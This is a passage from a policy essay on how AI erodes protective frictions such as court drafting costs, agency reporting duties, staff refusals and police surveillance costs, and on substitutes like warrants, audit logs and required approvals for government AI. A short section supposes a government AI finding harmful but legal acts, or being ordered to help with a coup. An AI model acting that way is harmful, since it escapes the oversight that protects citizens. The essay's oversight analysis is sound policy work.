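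| Language | Benefit letters only in English | The burden falls on claimants, and English has nothing to do with need | Harmful |
| Coordination | Petrol stations' difficulty in keeping prices high | It restrains sellers, competition law mostly reaches only agreements, and drivers can't easily see that prices are too high | Protective |
| Secrecy | The work of naming an anonymous writer | The writer can't become anonymous again, and AI helps the searcher more than the person hiding | Protective |

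A language barrier that keeps a claimant from getting benefits can also stop a foreign gang from running a telephone scam. Whether the barrier is harmful or protective depends on whom it hinders. Even a protective friction should not be preserved in every case. The expense of tracking people helps protect their privacy, but police following a kidnapper need the cheapest tracker they can get, which is why courts issue warrants.

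### Court filing costs

Having to write a lawsuit burdens a tenant with one grievance far more than a company with 10,000 debts to collect. The tenant has to do the work for every case, while the company's software does the drafting.

After chatbots took over much of the drafting in US federal courts, cases without lawyers kept ending in much the same ways. The need to draft therefore seems to have been a poor screen, because it kept out people whose claims were about as good as those of people already suing. However, complaints that sounded like a chatbot wrote them did worse.

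Judges also guard against bad claims, but their time is limited, so the work of drafting a claim protected the court's time, and through it everyone else in the queue, more than it protected defendants. The strain on state courts may be growing. In November 2026 Stanford HAI highlighted research by the law professor Daniel Ho, which found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil suits filed this year in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection cases. Signs of AI use don't mean that a suit is weak or that it was filed because of AI, since some of those plaintiffs would have sued anyway.

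Courts count their cases, so they will notice a rise in filings, and they can reverse much of it by raising a fee, which is a reason not to panic. Drafting costs look mostly harmful when people bring their own claims, and they gave little protection against companies that sue in bulk.

### Staff who refuse

The ability of soldiers and officials to refuse an order appears to be a protective friction. It restrains the strongest party, and it grows with the size of the plan because a larger plan needs more people to cooperate. AI would also help the leader who gives the order more than the people subject to it.

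It is much harder to say who gives up when staff refuse orders, because staff also block legitimate policies, as Kim Davis did in Kentucky. Courts and elections are another safeguard, but they usually come after the order, and in Seoul the lawmakers had less than three hours.

Clerks who can refuse an order are a friction that a government could lose without anyone noticing. If an agency replaces them with software one retirement at a time, each step saves money and nothing goes wrong until someone gives an order they would have refused. By then the agency can't quickly hire people who know the work.

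Whether staff independence is protective depends on what the staff control. Soldiers, police and others who can cut off somebody's rights could take part in rare but very large abuses, so their power to refuse is worth a good deal of delay. For village officials in Andhra Pradesh, who used their independence to steal wages, an ordinary comparison of benefits and harms is enough, and it favored the fingerprint readers.

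### Which reports were oversight?

Legislators often require agencies to report on their work. Each report takes staff time, and many are pointless, but some are required because an agency once hid something or might do so. Stanford researchers have used AI to find these requirements in the laws of all 50 US states, so the six questions can be tested on real cases.

For *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*, Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026) searched more than 500 million words of state law, which would take one person about 17 working years to read at 250 words a minute. Their tool, a research system for finding every law of a given kind (Stanford HAI, *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*), looked for every provision that requires a state agency to send a substantial written report to another state body or to publish one. It found 41,925 provisions, requiring perhaps 47,305 reports.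 It also found 92% of the more than 1,800 reports on one state's own list.

California's reporting duties grew from about 700 in 2000 to about 3,800 in November 2025. Democratic states have more reporting duties, even allowing for the size of their governments, but party accounts for only 1.4% of the variation. Even so, critics on the left and right often blame Democrats for this kind of growth.

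Some of the reporting duties clearly no longer serve a purpose. New York's Board of Regents must still report on "subversive" teachers under a Red Scare law, although the Supreme Court found the requirement unconstitutional in 1967. The Federal Reserve still reports every year on a dollar coin program that ended in 2012. In San Francisco, a planning report overstated evictions by about 1,600 homes, an error of 40%, and nobody noticed. Maryland's legislators would need between 140 and 558 hours to read one year's reports, and their session lasts 13 weeks.

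It is harder to tell which of the remaining reports provide oversight. Staff at four Maryland agencies marked nearly 20% of their reports for removal or merging. They know best when a program has closed or when half of one report repeats another, but they also work for the agency the report is supposed to restrain. Maryland's Department of Juvenile Services must report each year how many of the children it placed in residential care reoffended. Its managers might honestly find that report a burden, but they are the wrong people to decide whether it should continue.

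Downloads are a more neutral measure but a crude one. California's jet fuel report costs $2,251 a quarter and gets five downloads a year, or about $1,800 per download. The state's technology plan, the most expensive report, costs about $871,700 and had more than 31,000 downloads in eight months, or at most about $28 per download. But a rarely downloaded report can still be important. One of the five people who download the jet fuel report could be an auditor who finds missing tax money, and few people will ever download a report on children in care.

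Ho and colleagues also estimate that agencies may never have filed about 30% of California's recurring reports. They argue that legislators would have demanded the reports if they were critical to oversight. That is partly right. Legislators sometimes request a report because they lack the votes for anything stronger, and nobody follows up after they leave office. But agencies have the most reason not to file reports that would embarrass them. The 30% estimate doesn't separate those reports from ones nobody wanted anymore, and it may also include reports that agencies finished but never sent to the office that tracks them.

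Two of the six questions help here. If another report contains the same facts, an agency can safely drop the duplicate. If nobody would notice the loss, the legislature should be slower to cut, especially when the people concerned can't lobby. Ho and colleagues propose that reporting duties expire by default after, say, five years unless the legislature renews them. This would have ended the coin report, but it would also let the juvenile justice report lapse without a vote, which is the silent kind of loss Surden warned about. The legislature could exempt such reports in advance, but only if somebody identified them first.

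AI also weakens the complaint that nobody reads these documents. Software can go through Maryland's 41,871 pages in far less time than a legislative session, and it might have caught the wrong eviction figure. Some reports that were a waste of time in 2020 may now be worth writing, as long as agencies don't respond by using chatbots to produce more pages.

Governments are already acting on searches of their legal text. San Francisco found 528 required reports and targeted 140 for elimination (Cato Institute, *Breaking Bureaucracy with Artificial Intelligence*). In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered agencies to remove outdated rules, fees and reports. Some of the rules being cleared are about the Y2K computer bug (King, 2026, *New York trying to purge some outdated regulations*). A package of 75 changes in October would cut duplicate health care reporting and broaden the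 qualifications for child care workers (*New York advances 75 reforms covering college costs, child care and business*, 2026). The Y2K rules can be removed without much thought. Qualifications for child care workers keep out some capable people and perhaps some dangerous ones, and a search of the legal text can't show how many of each.

### Does removing friction weaken institutions?

Woodrow Hartzog, who also worked on the speeding ticket experiment, and Jessica Silbey, another law professor, think AI threatens much more than a few safeguards. They define an institution as the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine, law or journalism. They argue that AI damages institutions because staff who hand their work to software lose their skills, people who work with machines lose touch with one another, and automated decisions remove the points at which somebody would have reflected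 or objected. For example, when an insurer's software decides which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn only that the cost has gone up, and nobody can argue with the rule because it is inside the software. Hartzog and Silbey call AI a "poison pill" even when people use it well, though they concede that institutions are slow and expensive and need fixing.

The Cato Institute's article takes nearly the opposite view, that institutional friction is strangling the economy and AI may be the best chance to cut it. Americans spend about 10.5 billion hours a year on 106 billion government forms, according to a Chamber of Commerce analysis it cites. That is about 32 hours per person, but only six minutes per form. The average form is therefore closer to the short identity check than to the two-hour form, and the worst of the burden probably comes from a minority of long ones. Like a sludge audit,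 the article measures the burden of the forms but not the harm they prevent.

The article gives a good example from Honolulu, where the city used AI to streamline residential building permits and completion times fell by 70%. The article compares the system to one that flags missing documents and mistakes before they send an application to the back of the line. Software that points out a missing page doesn't seem to deprive the city of any moment of reflection. But cutting red tape can also do harm. For pandemic unemployment aid, Congress dropped the requirement to prove past work, and thieves filed claims in bulk.

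In January 2026, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, answered Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI destroys institutions by asking, "compared to…what?" The law professor Paul Horwitz quotes this as Perlman's central question in his Jotwell review of both papers. Hartzog and Silbey describe institutions as they are supposed to work. But someone who can't afford a lawyer is choosing between a flawed chatbot and nothing, so it makes little sense to compare the chatbot with a good lawyer.

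Horwitz sees the disagreement as between ordinary cost-benefit analysis and a precautionary principle, which holds that some losses are so terrible and permanent that people should act before they have proof. Each approach suits some frictions. Precaution makes sense for the soldiers in Seoul, but much less for Tennessee's expungement clinic, where a mistake on one petition doesn't bring down the courts. Hartzog and Silbey's argument is strongest where software replaces a person inside an institution who could have objected, and weakest where software helps an outsider get in.

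Horwitz adds that institutions were losing authority long before chatbots, and that AI is speeding up the decline. If he is right, it would be hard to tell how much of any future damage AI had caused.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* treats AI as a social technology like markets and bureaucracies, which also work by reducing complicated lives to a few simple categories. Such technologies solve some problems, worsen others and create new ones. The paper also notes that developers who train a statistical model to do well on average accept worse results in rare situations, sometimes without any signal that something is wrong. Forms also handle unusual cases badly, but an applicant whose life didn't fit the boxes could sometimes find a clerk who would listen. A program that looks better on average after automation may therefore be failing the people with the most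 unusual problems.

### Who benefits from keeping things difficult

Anyone who defends friction also has to answer the charge of defending the status quo. Ho and colleagues cite research on local planning meetings, where the attendees are older, richer homeowners who want to limit building. The effort of attending screens out the renters who would have lived in the new apartments. Each new procedure also gives anyone who can afford a lawyer another ground for challenging the agency. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor whose work Ho and colleagues draw on, argues that the public judges an agency far more by whether it is capable, prompt and fair than by whether it followed every procedure.

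People who defend a friction as a safeguard are often the ones who profit from it, and they are usually better organized than the people it keeps out. Banks, for example, can praise the care that goes into moving an account, while customers who find it hard to leave are rarely organized to object. This is a good reason to follow Mowshowitz in treating friction as bad by default, and to require anyone who wants to keep a friction to name the abuse it prevents.

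But removing friction can also help people who already hold power. When AI does the work, investigators no longer have to follow suspects by car, and presidents no longer have to persuade their staff. Most of the people these obstacles protected don't know they were protected, so they won't organize to keep the obstacles. Surden advises policymakers to decide openly whether to keep them instead of leaving the outcome to the technology.

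AI may even strengthen the homeowners at the planning meeting. A chatbot can write a ten-page objection to a new apartment building that cites the zoning code in a few minutes, and the homeowner no longer has to attend. The builder still needs surveys, drawings and a series of permits. Mowshowitz's point about relative friction applies here, because AI has reduced the work of objecting much more than the work of building.

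## What can replace a protective friction that is lost

A government that wants to restore a lost protection has to use a rule, a fee or a built-in delay. Banning chatbots would not bring back the effort it once took to draft a lawsuit or follow a car, because the tools are already widespread. American judges have been replacing lost protections for decades in cases about police searches.

### Courts that tighten and loosen the rules

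Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, starts from an imaginary "Year Zero" in which neither police nor criminals have any tools. Police can watch people in public, question witnesses, search houses and make arrests, and the limits on searches strike a balance between police power and privacy. Every new tool upsets that balance. Kerr argues that the Supreme Court usually tightens the rules when a tool makes evidence much easier to get and loosens them when a tool makes it much harder. He calls this equilibrium adjustment and compares judges to drivers trying to hold a constant speed over hills.

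The theory makes sense of rules that otherwise look arbitrary. Police need a warrant to search a home but not a car, since a suspect can drive the car away. They also need one to point a heat sensor at a house. Slobogin (2012), another law professor, objects that most of Kerr's examples don't support the theory well. He also considers it a form of originalism, which ties the Constitution to its meaning at the founding, and thinks it has all the problems of that approach. Because the theory allows for both tightening and loosening, it can fit many past cases, so rulings after 2011 are a fairer test.

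In 2011, Detroit police obtained, without a warrant, phone company records that tracked Timothy Carpenter's movements over 127 days, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Carpenter v. United States*. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that getting such records is a search, partly because following someone for a long time used to be too difficult and costly for police to do often. Kerr's theory would have predicted that ruling, and in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Carpenter Adjustment* (2026) he calls it the Court's equilibrium adjustment for network records other than the content of messages.

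The next case concerned geofence warrants, in which police draw a circle around a crime scene and require a company to reveal which phones were inside it. In May 2019 a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, and more than three weeks later police still had no suspect. Google then gave them anonymized data on 19 phones that had been within 150 meters around the time of the robbery, more data on nine of those phones, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court majority that this was a search, even though the police had looked at only two hours of his movements.

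At Bankston and Soltani's estimated prices, five agents in five cars could have followed Chatrie for two hours for $550, so the old friction would have protected him very little if the police had already suspected him. But the police could not have afforded to follow everyone near every bank in case of a robbery. Kagan emphasized the power to look back and see who had been at any place.

*Chatrie* moved in the direction Kerr's theory predicts, but it seems to have gone further than the theory would. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the search was short, centered on a public place and used data that Chatrie had agreed to share. Kerr called the opinion surprising in Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*. He thinks people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they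 do at home, which would go beyond restoring an old balance.

### How long the correction took

| Police technique | Starting point | Ruling that protected people | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretapping | Supreme Court allowed it without a warrant, 1928 | 1967 | 39 |
| Phone company location records | Police obtained Carpenter's, 2011 | 2018 | 7 |
| Geofence warrants | Google received its first, 2016 | 2026 | 10 |

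Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. If each 2020 warrant had covered as many phones as the one in Chatrie's case, police would have received data on more than 200,000 phones that year. Google largely ended the practice in July 2025, when it began storing location histories on users' own devices. It says it can no longer answer such warrants. The Court ruled eleven months later, and Alito called the procedure "now-obsolete."

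Kerr thinks courts should wait until a technology settles. An early mistake can last for decades, as it did with wiretapping, and waiting leaves room for legislators, who can revise a rule more easily. But legislators then have to act. Congress passed no law on geofence warrants during those ten years, and the Senate never passed the House's 2024 bill on government purchases of personal data. Surden's advice to act while a technology is still spreading makes more sense for legislators than for judges.

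Relying on courts also means relying on defendants to bring these cases, and they have little reason to, because judges generally admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant or an existing precedent. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the ruling will almost certainly not help Chatrie himself. It matters more for other apps that still collect location data, such as Starbucks's. The Court left open whether any geofence warrant can be valid. The case also doesn't settle whether police can buy similar records from a broker, since here they had demanded them from Google.

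Some of these protections also weaken as the technology they cover becomes common. The Court's 2001 ruling on heat sensors covered technology "not in general public use," but by 2010 people could buy a simple infrared thermometer for about $50. A rule like that would offer little protection against AI tools that anyone can use on a phone.

### Friction on purpose

Engineers can put a friction back directly. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) describes systems that their designers made slower or more wasteful than necessary because the most efficient version would have been unfair or unsafe. One example is IEX, a US stock exchange that delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through 38 miles of coiled fiber-optic cable.

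Suppose an investor has an order on IEX to sell shares at the market price, and the price rises on other exchanges. A high-speed trader who sees the change first could race to IEX and buy at the old price. The coil of cable delays the trader's order, while IEX receives prices from other exchanges without that delay and updates the investor's order in time. The wait is hundreds of times shorter than a blink, so an ordinary investor wouldn't notice it. Faster software doesn't help the trader, because the delay comes from the length of the cable.

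Brett Frischmann and Susan Benesch (2023) argue in *Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* that governments could require online frictions such as a pause before posting. US courts let a city limit how loud a concert in a park can be, provided the rule ignores what the performers are saying, serves a significant purpose and leaves them other ways to reach people. Frischmann and Benesch think a required pause could pass the same test. A court might still ask for evidence that the pause works.

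The best evidence on delays comes from handgun sales. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) used every change in US states' waiting periods since 1970 and found that a delay of a few days reduced gun homicides by about 17%. It estimated that the 17 jurisdictions with waiting periods avoided about 750 gun homicides a year. States that adopt waiting periods may differ in other ways, so the paper also examined a federal law that imposed a temporary wait on some states in 1994. The results supported the same conclusion.

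The 1994 wait lasted up to five business days, and its official purpose was to give local police time to check the buyer. In 1998 a computerized instant check replaced it. The new system checked buyers faster, but it also removed the time for an angry buyer to calm down. The wait had a drawback too, since someone threatened by a violent ex-partner may want a gun that day.

Evidence on message forwarding is weaker. In 2019 WhatsApp began limiting users worldwide to forwarding a message to five chats at once. In April 2020 it cut this to one chat for messages that had already been forwarded many times, and soon reported a 70% drop in such messages. That is the company's own figure, and it measures the number of messages rather than how many people believed a rumor. Melo, Vieira and colleagues simulated the five-chat limit with data from Brazil, India and Indonesia in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation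 by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), and found that it slowed rumors considerably but didn't stop the most contagious ones. A chat could be a group of up to 256 people at the time, so five forwards could reach 1,280 people.

An AI agent could copy a rumor and paste it into 500 chats as a new message, so a limit on the forward button will matter less as agents spread. A waiting period, such as five days, holds up better because software can't make the time pass faster.

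### Substitutes compared

| What AI weakens | Possible substitute | Who is newly excluded | Will it hold as AI improves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work of drafting a claim | Refundable fee | People who can't spare the money for a few weeks | Mostly, but staff must decide who gets a refund |
| The work of recruiting real people | Verified identity, with a cap per person | People without documents or with a reason to stay anonymous | Only if forging an identity stays hard |
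| Clumsy language that exposed foreign scammers | Verified identity for banks and officials who call or write | People without the device that does the checking | Better than spotting bad grammar |
| The labor of watching and reading | Warrant for bulk analysis | Victims of crimes that have no suspect | Only if judges really read the applications |
| Staff who might refuse an order | Second approval | People waiting for an urgent decision | Poorly, if one person approves hundreds a day |
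| Insiders who might talk | Logs open to outside audit | Few, though logs can expose the people they mention | Yes, if outsiders hold a copy |

A refundable fee avoids the main defect of a flat one, which discourages reasonable small claims. Suppose a court charges €50 and returns it unless a judge finds the claim abusive. A flat €50 fee would discourage a claimant with a 60% chance of recovering €70, but a refundable one lets them file at almost no risk. Someone who files 1,000 baseless claims has to put up €50,000 and will probably lose most of it. The fee still shuts out anyone who doesn't have €50 when they file, even if the court will return it later. The court could instead bill only abusive claimants afterwards, but it would then need to know who they are.

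Verifying identity would prevent one person from commenting under many names, and a cap of one comment per person would have reduced a student's 7.7 million net neutrality comments to one. Agencies would also need a page limit, since one verified person can still send 4,000 pages. A similar cap on records requests would be too tight for some honest people, such as a local reporter who files dozens a year. Identity checks can also reduce the help people get, as in Jharkhand, where households without a registered ID got less grain. And a government that checks everyone's identity builds up a list of who complained about what, which would be dangerous in the wrong hands, as the Dutch population registers were under Nazi occupation.

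Geofence warrants show the risk of relying on warrants alone. The number of requests to Google rose more than elevenfold in two years, even though police were already getting warrants. A warrant requires an officer to give reasons, but software can draft the application, and a judge who receives 50 polished ones a day may not study any of them. A legislature could also limit how many people one search may cover. That would make some crimes harder to investigate, because the police in Virginia had no other way forward after interviewing witnesses and watching the camera footage.

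Second approvals restore only a little of the protection that a large staff gave. If 5% of people would refuse an unlawful order, a plan that needs fifty people goes ahead about 8% of the time, but one that needs two approvals goes ahead about 90% of the time. The approvers therefore have to be people the leader didn't choose and can't fire. They also need enough time, since someone who has to approve 480 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day gets one minute for each.

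A log records what a system did, so an investigator no longer depends on someone inside being willing to talk. AI makes logs more useful because it can read all of them. But a log helps only afterwards, which is too late if the system was ordered to help carry out a coup.

### Rules for government AI

Replacing officials with software could remove the people who refuse orders, so most proposals for government AI try to build some resistance back in. The best known is law-following AI, in which developers would train government systems to obey the law rather than follow every instruction. An unlawful order would then fail even if no official was left to refuse it. Nobody has yet settled which laws the systems should follow or how sure a system must be that an order is illegal before refusing it.

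O'Keefe helped develop that idea but no longer thinks it is enough, as he explains in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026). Laws have gaps, and a clever system could find a harmful act that is legal. He imagines an AI that combines purchased data, security camera footage and mortgage applications to look for possible crimes, then obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of real crimes. But a government could also use it against political opponents and ignore its friends, and defendants rarely manage to prove that a prosecution was selective.

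O'Keefe therefore wants Congress to ban certain kinds of AI by default in high-risk areas, perhaps including criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military operations inside the country. A president who wanted to use AI in one of these areas would send Congress a detailed proposal describing the system, its safeguards, its test results and who could operate it. Congress would then approve, amend or reject the proposal through ordinary legislation. Narrow AI tools and testing would be approved in advance. Federal employees and suppliers who willfully broke the ban would face penalties.

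He compares this with the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If one system can do the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as the choice of the person who runs it. Legislators also can't write a rule for every situation in advance, but they can judge a particular system, as they judge a nominee's record and character.

The most obvious objection is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. O'Keefe concedes that this is reasonable and proposes a new research office with separate staff for each party. Gridlock would also favor caution under his plan, since a system that Congress never approved would stay banned. That would protect people from dangerous systems but could keep useful ones from investigators for years.

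Enacting the ban in the first place would be harder, because the president would have to sign a law restricting himself or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. Congress has not enacted the plan.

*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research group that studies how AI could concentrate power, suggests smaller steps that could go into the defense and intelligence bills Congress passes every year. Agencies would log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would report suspicious behavior to a court or a congressional committee. The Government Accountability Office would get more capacity to audit national security systems, and whistleblowers in those agencies would find it easier to talk to Congress.

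Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorize the use of autonomous weapons, restricting where the weapons can operate, and limiting how much force one person can command. At present only a Defense Department directive governs these weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military. An executive order requires government AI to be truth-seeking and politically neutral, but a later president could revoke it.

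Companies can't easily fill the gap, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data on how their models are used. Forethought argues that AI systems are easier to audit than people because they write out their reasoning and leave records. Records of what a system did, such as the files it opened and the orders it sent, are probably more reliable than its explanation of why it did it.

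Forethought also takes seriously the objection that safeguards slow adoption, since a democracy that falls behind a foreign rival may lose what the safeguards protect. It favors rules that reduce capability only slightly. A log fits that description better than a vote in Congress, but it can't stop anything by itself.

### Rules that wait until compliance is cheap

AI can also make safeguards less burdensome. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes "automatability triggers," which would bring a regulation into force only once software can do most of the work of complying with it. The idea is partly a compromise, since O'Keefe generally leans toward regulating AI and Frazier against it.

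Their example is a law that would fine anyone who, without permission, exports an AI model that could substantially help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would cover only models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train. Today, testing for this danger relies heavily on human experts, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Under the trigger, the law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed that:

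- wrongly flagged no more than 1% of harmless models and missed no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- cost no more than $10,000 per model, and was available to every company on fair terms;
- produced a summary that a person could check.

At $10,000, the test would cost at most 0.1% of the computing bill. If 1,000 models were tested and five were dangerous, the test would also flag about ten harmless ones, few enough for experts to review by hand.

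The harmful ability could arrive before the cheap test does. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this, and say the choice depends on whether policymakers worry more about acting too early or too late. Their draft also leaves the finding to one official, so a secretary who disliked the law could delay it. Setting a date when the law takes effect regardless would limit both problems, though companies might then have to comply before doing so was cheap.

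O'Keefe and Frazier also note that software can't remove the cost of a rule that requires time to pass, such as a six-month wait before a company releases a new model's weights. This is a drawback for a company trying to comply, but it makes a waiting period hard to evade.

The same kind of trigger could protect people from a new check they aren't ready for. Andhra Pradesh used a rough version when it moved each village to Smartcard payments only after enough recipients had enrolled. Jharkhand could have waited until nearly every household had a registered ID before its ration shops required a fingerprint. Jharkhand would still have needed a paper list like Andhra Pradesh's for households whose registration failed.
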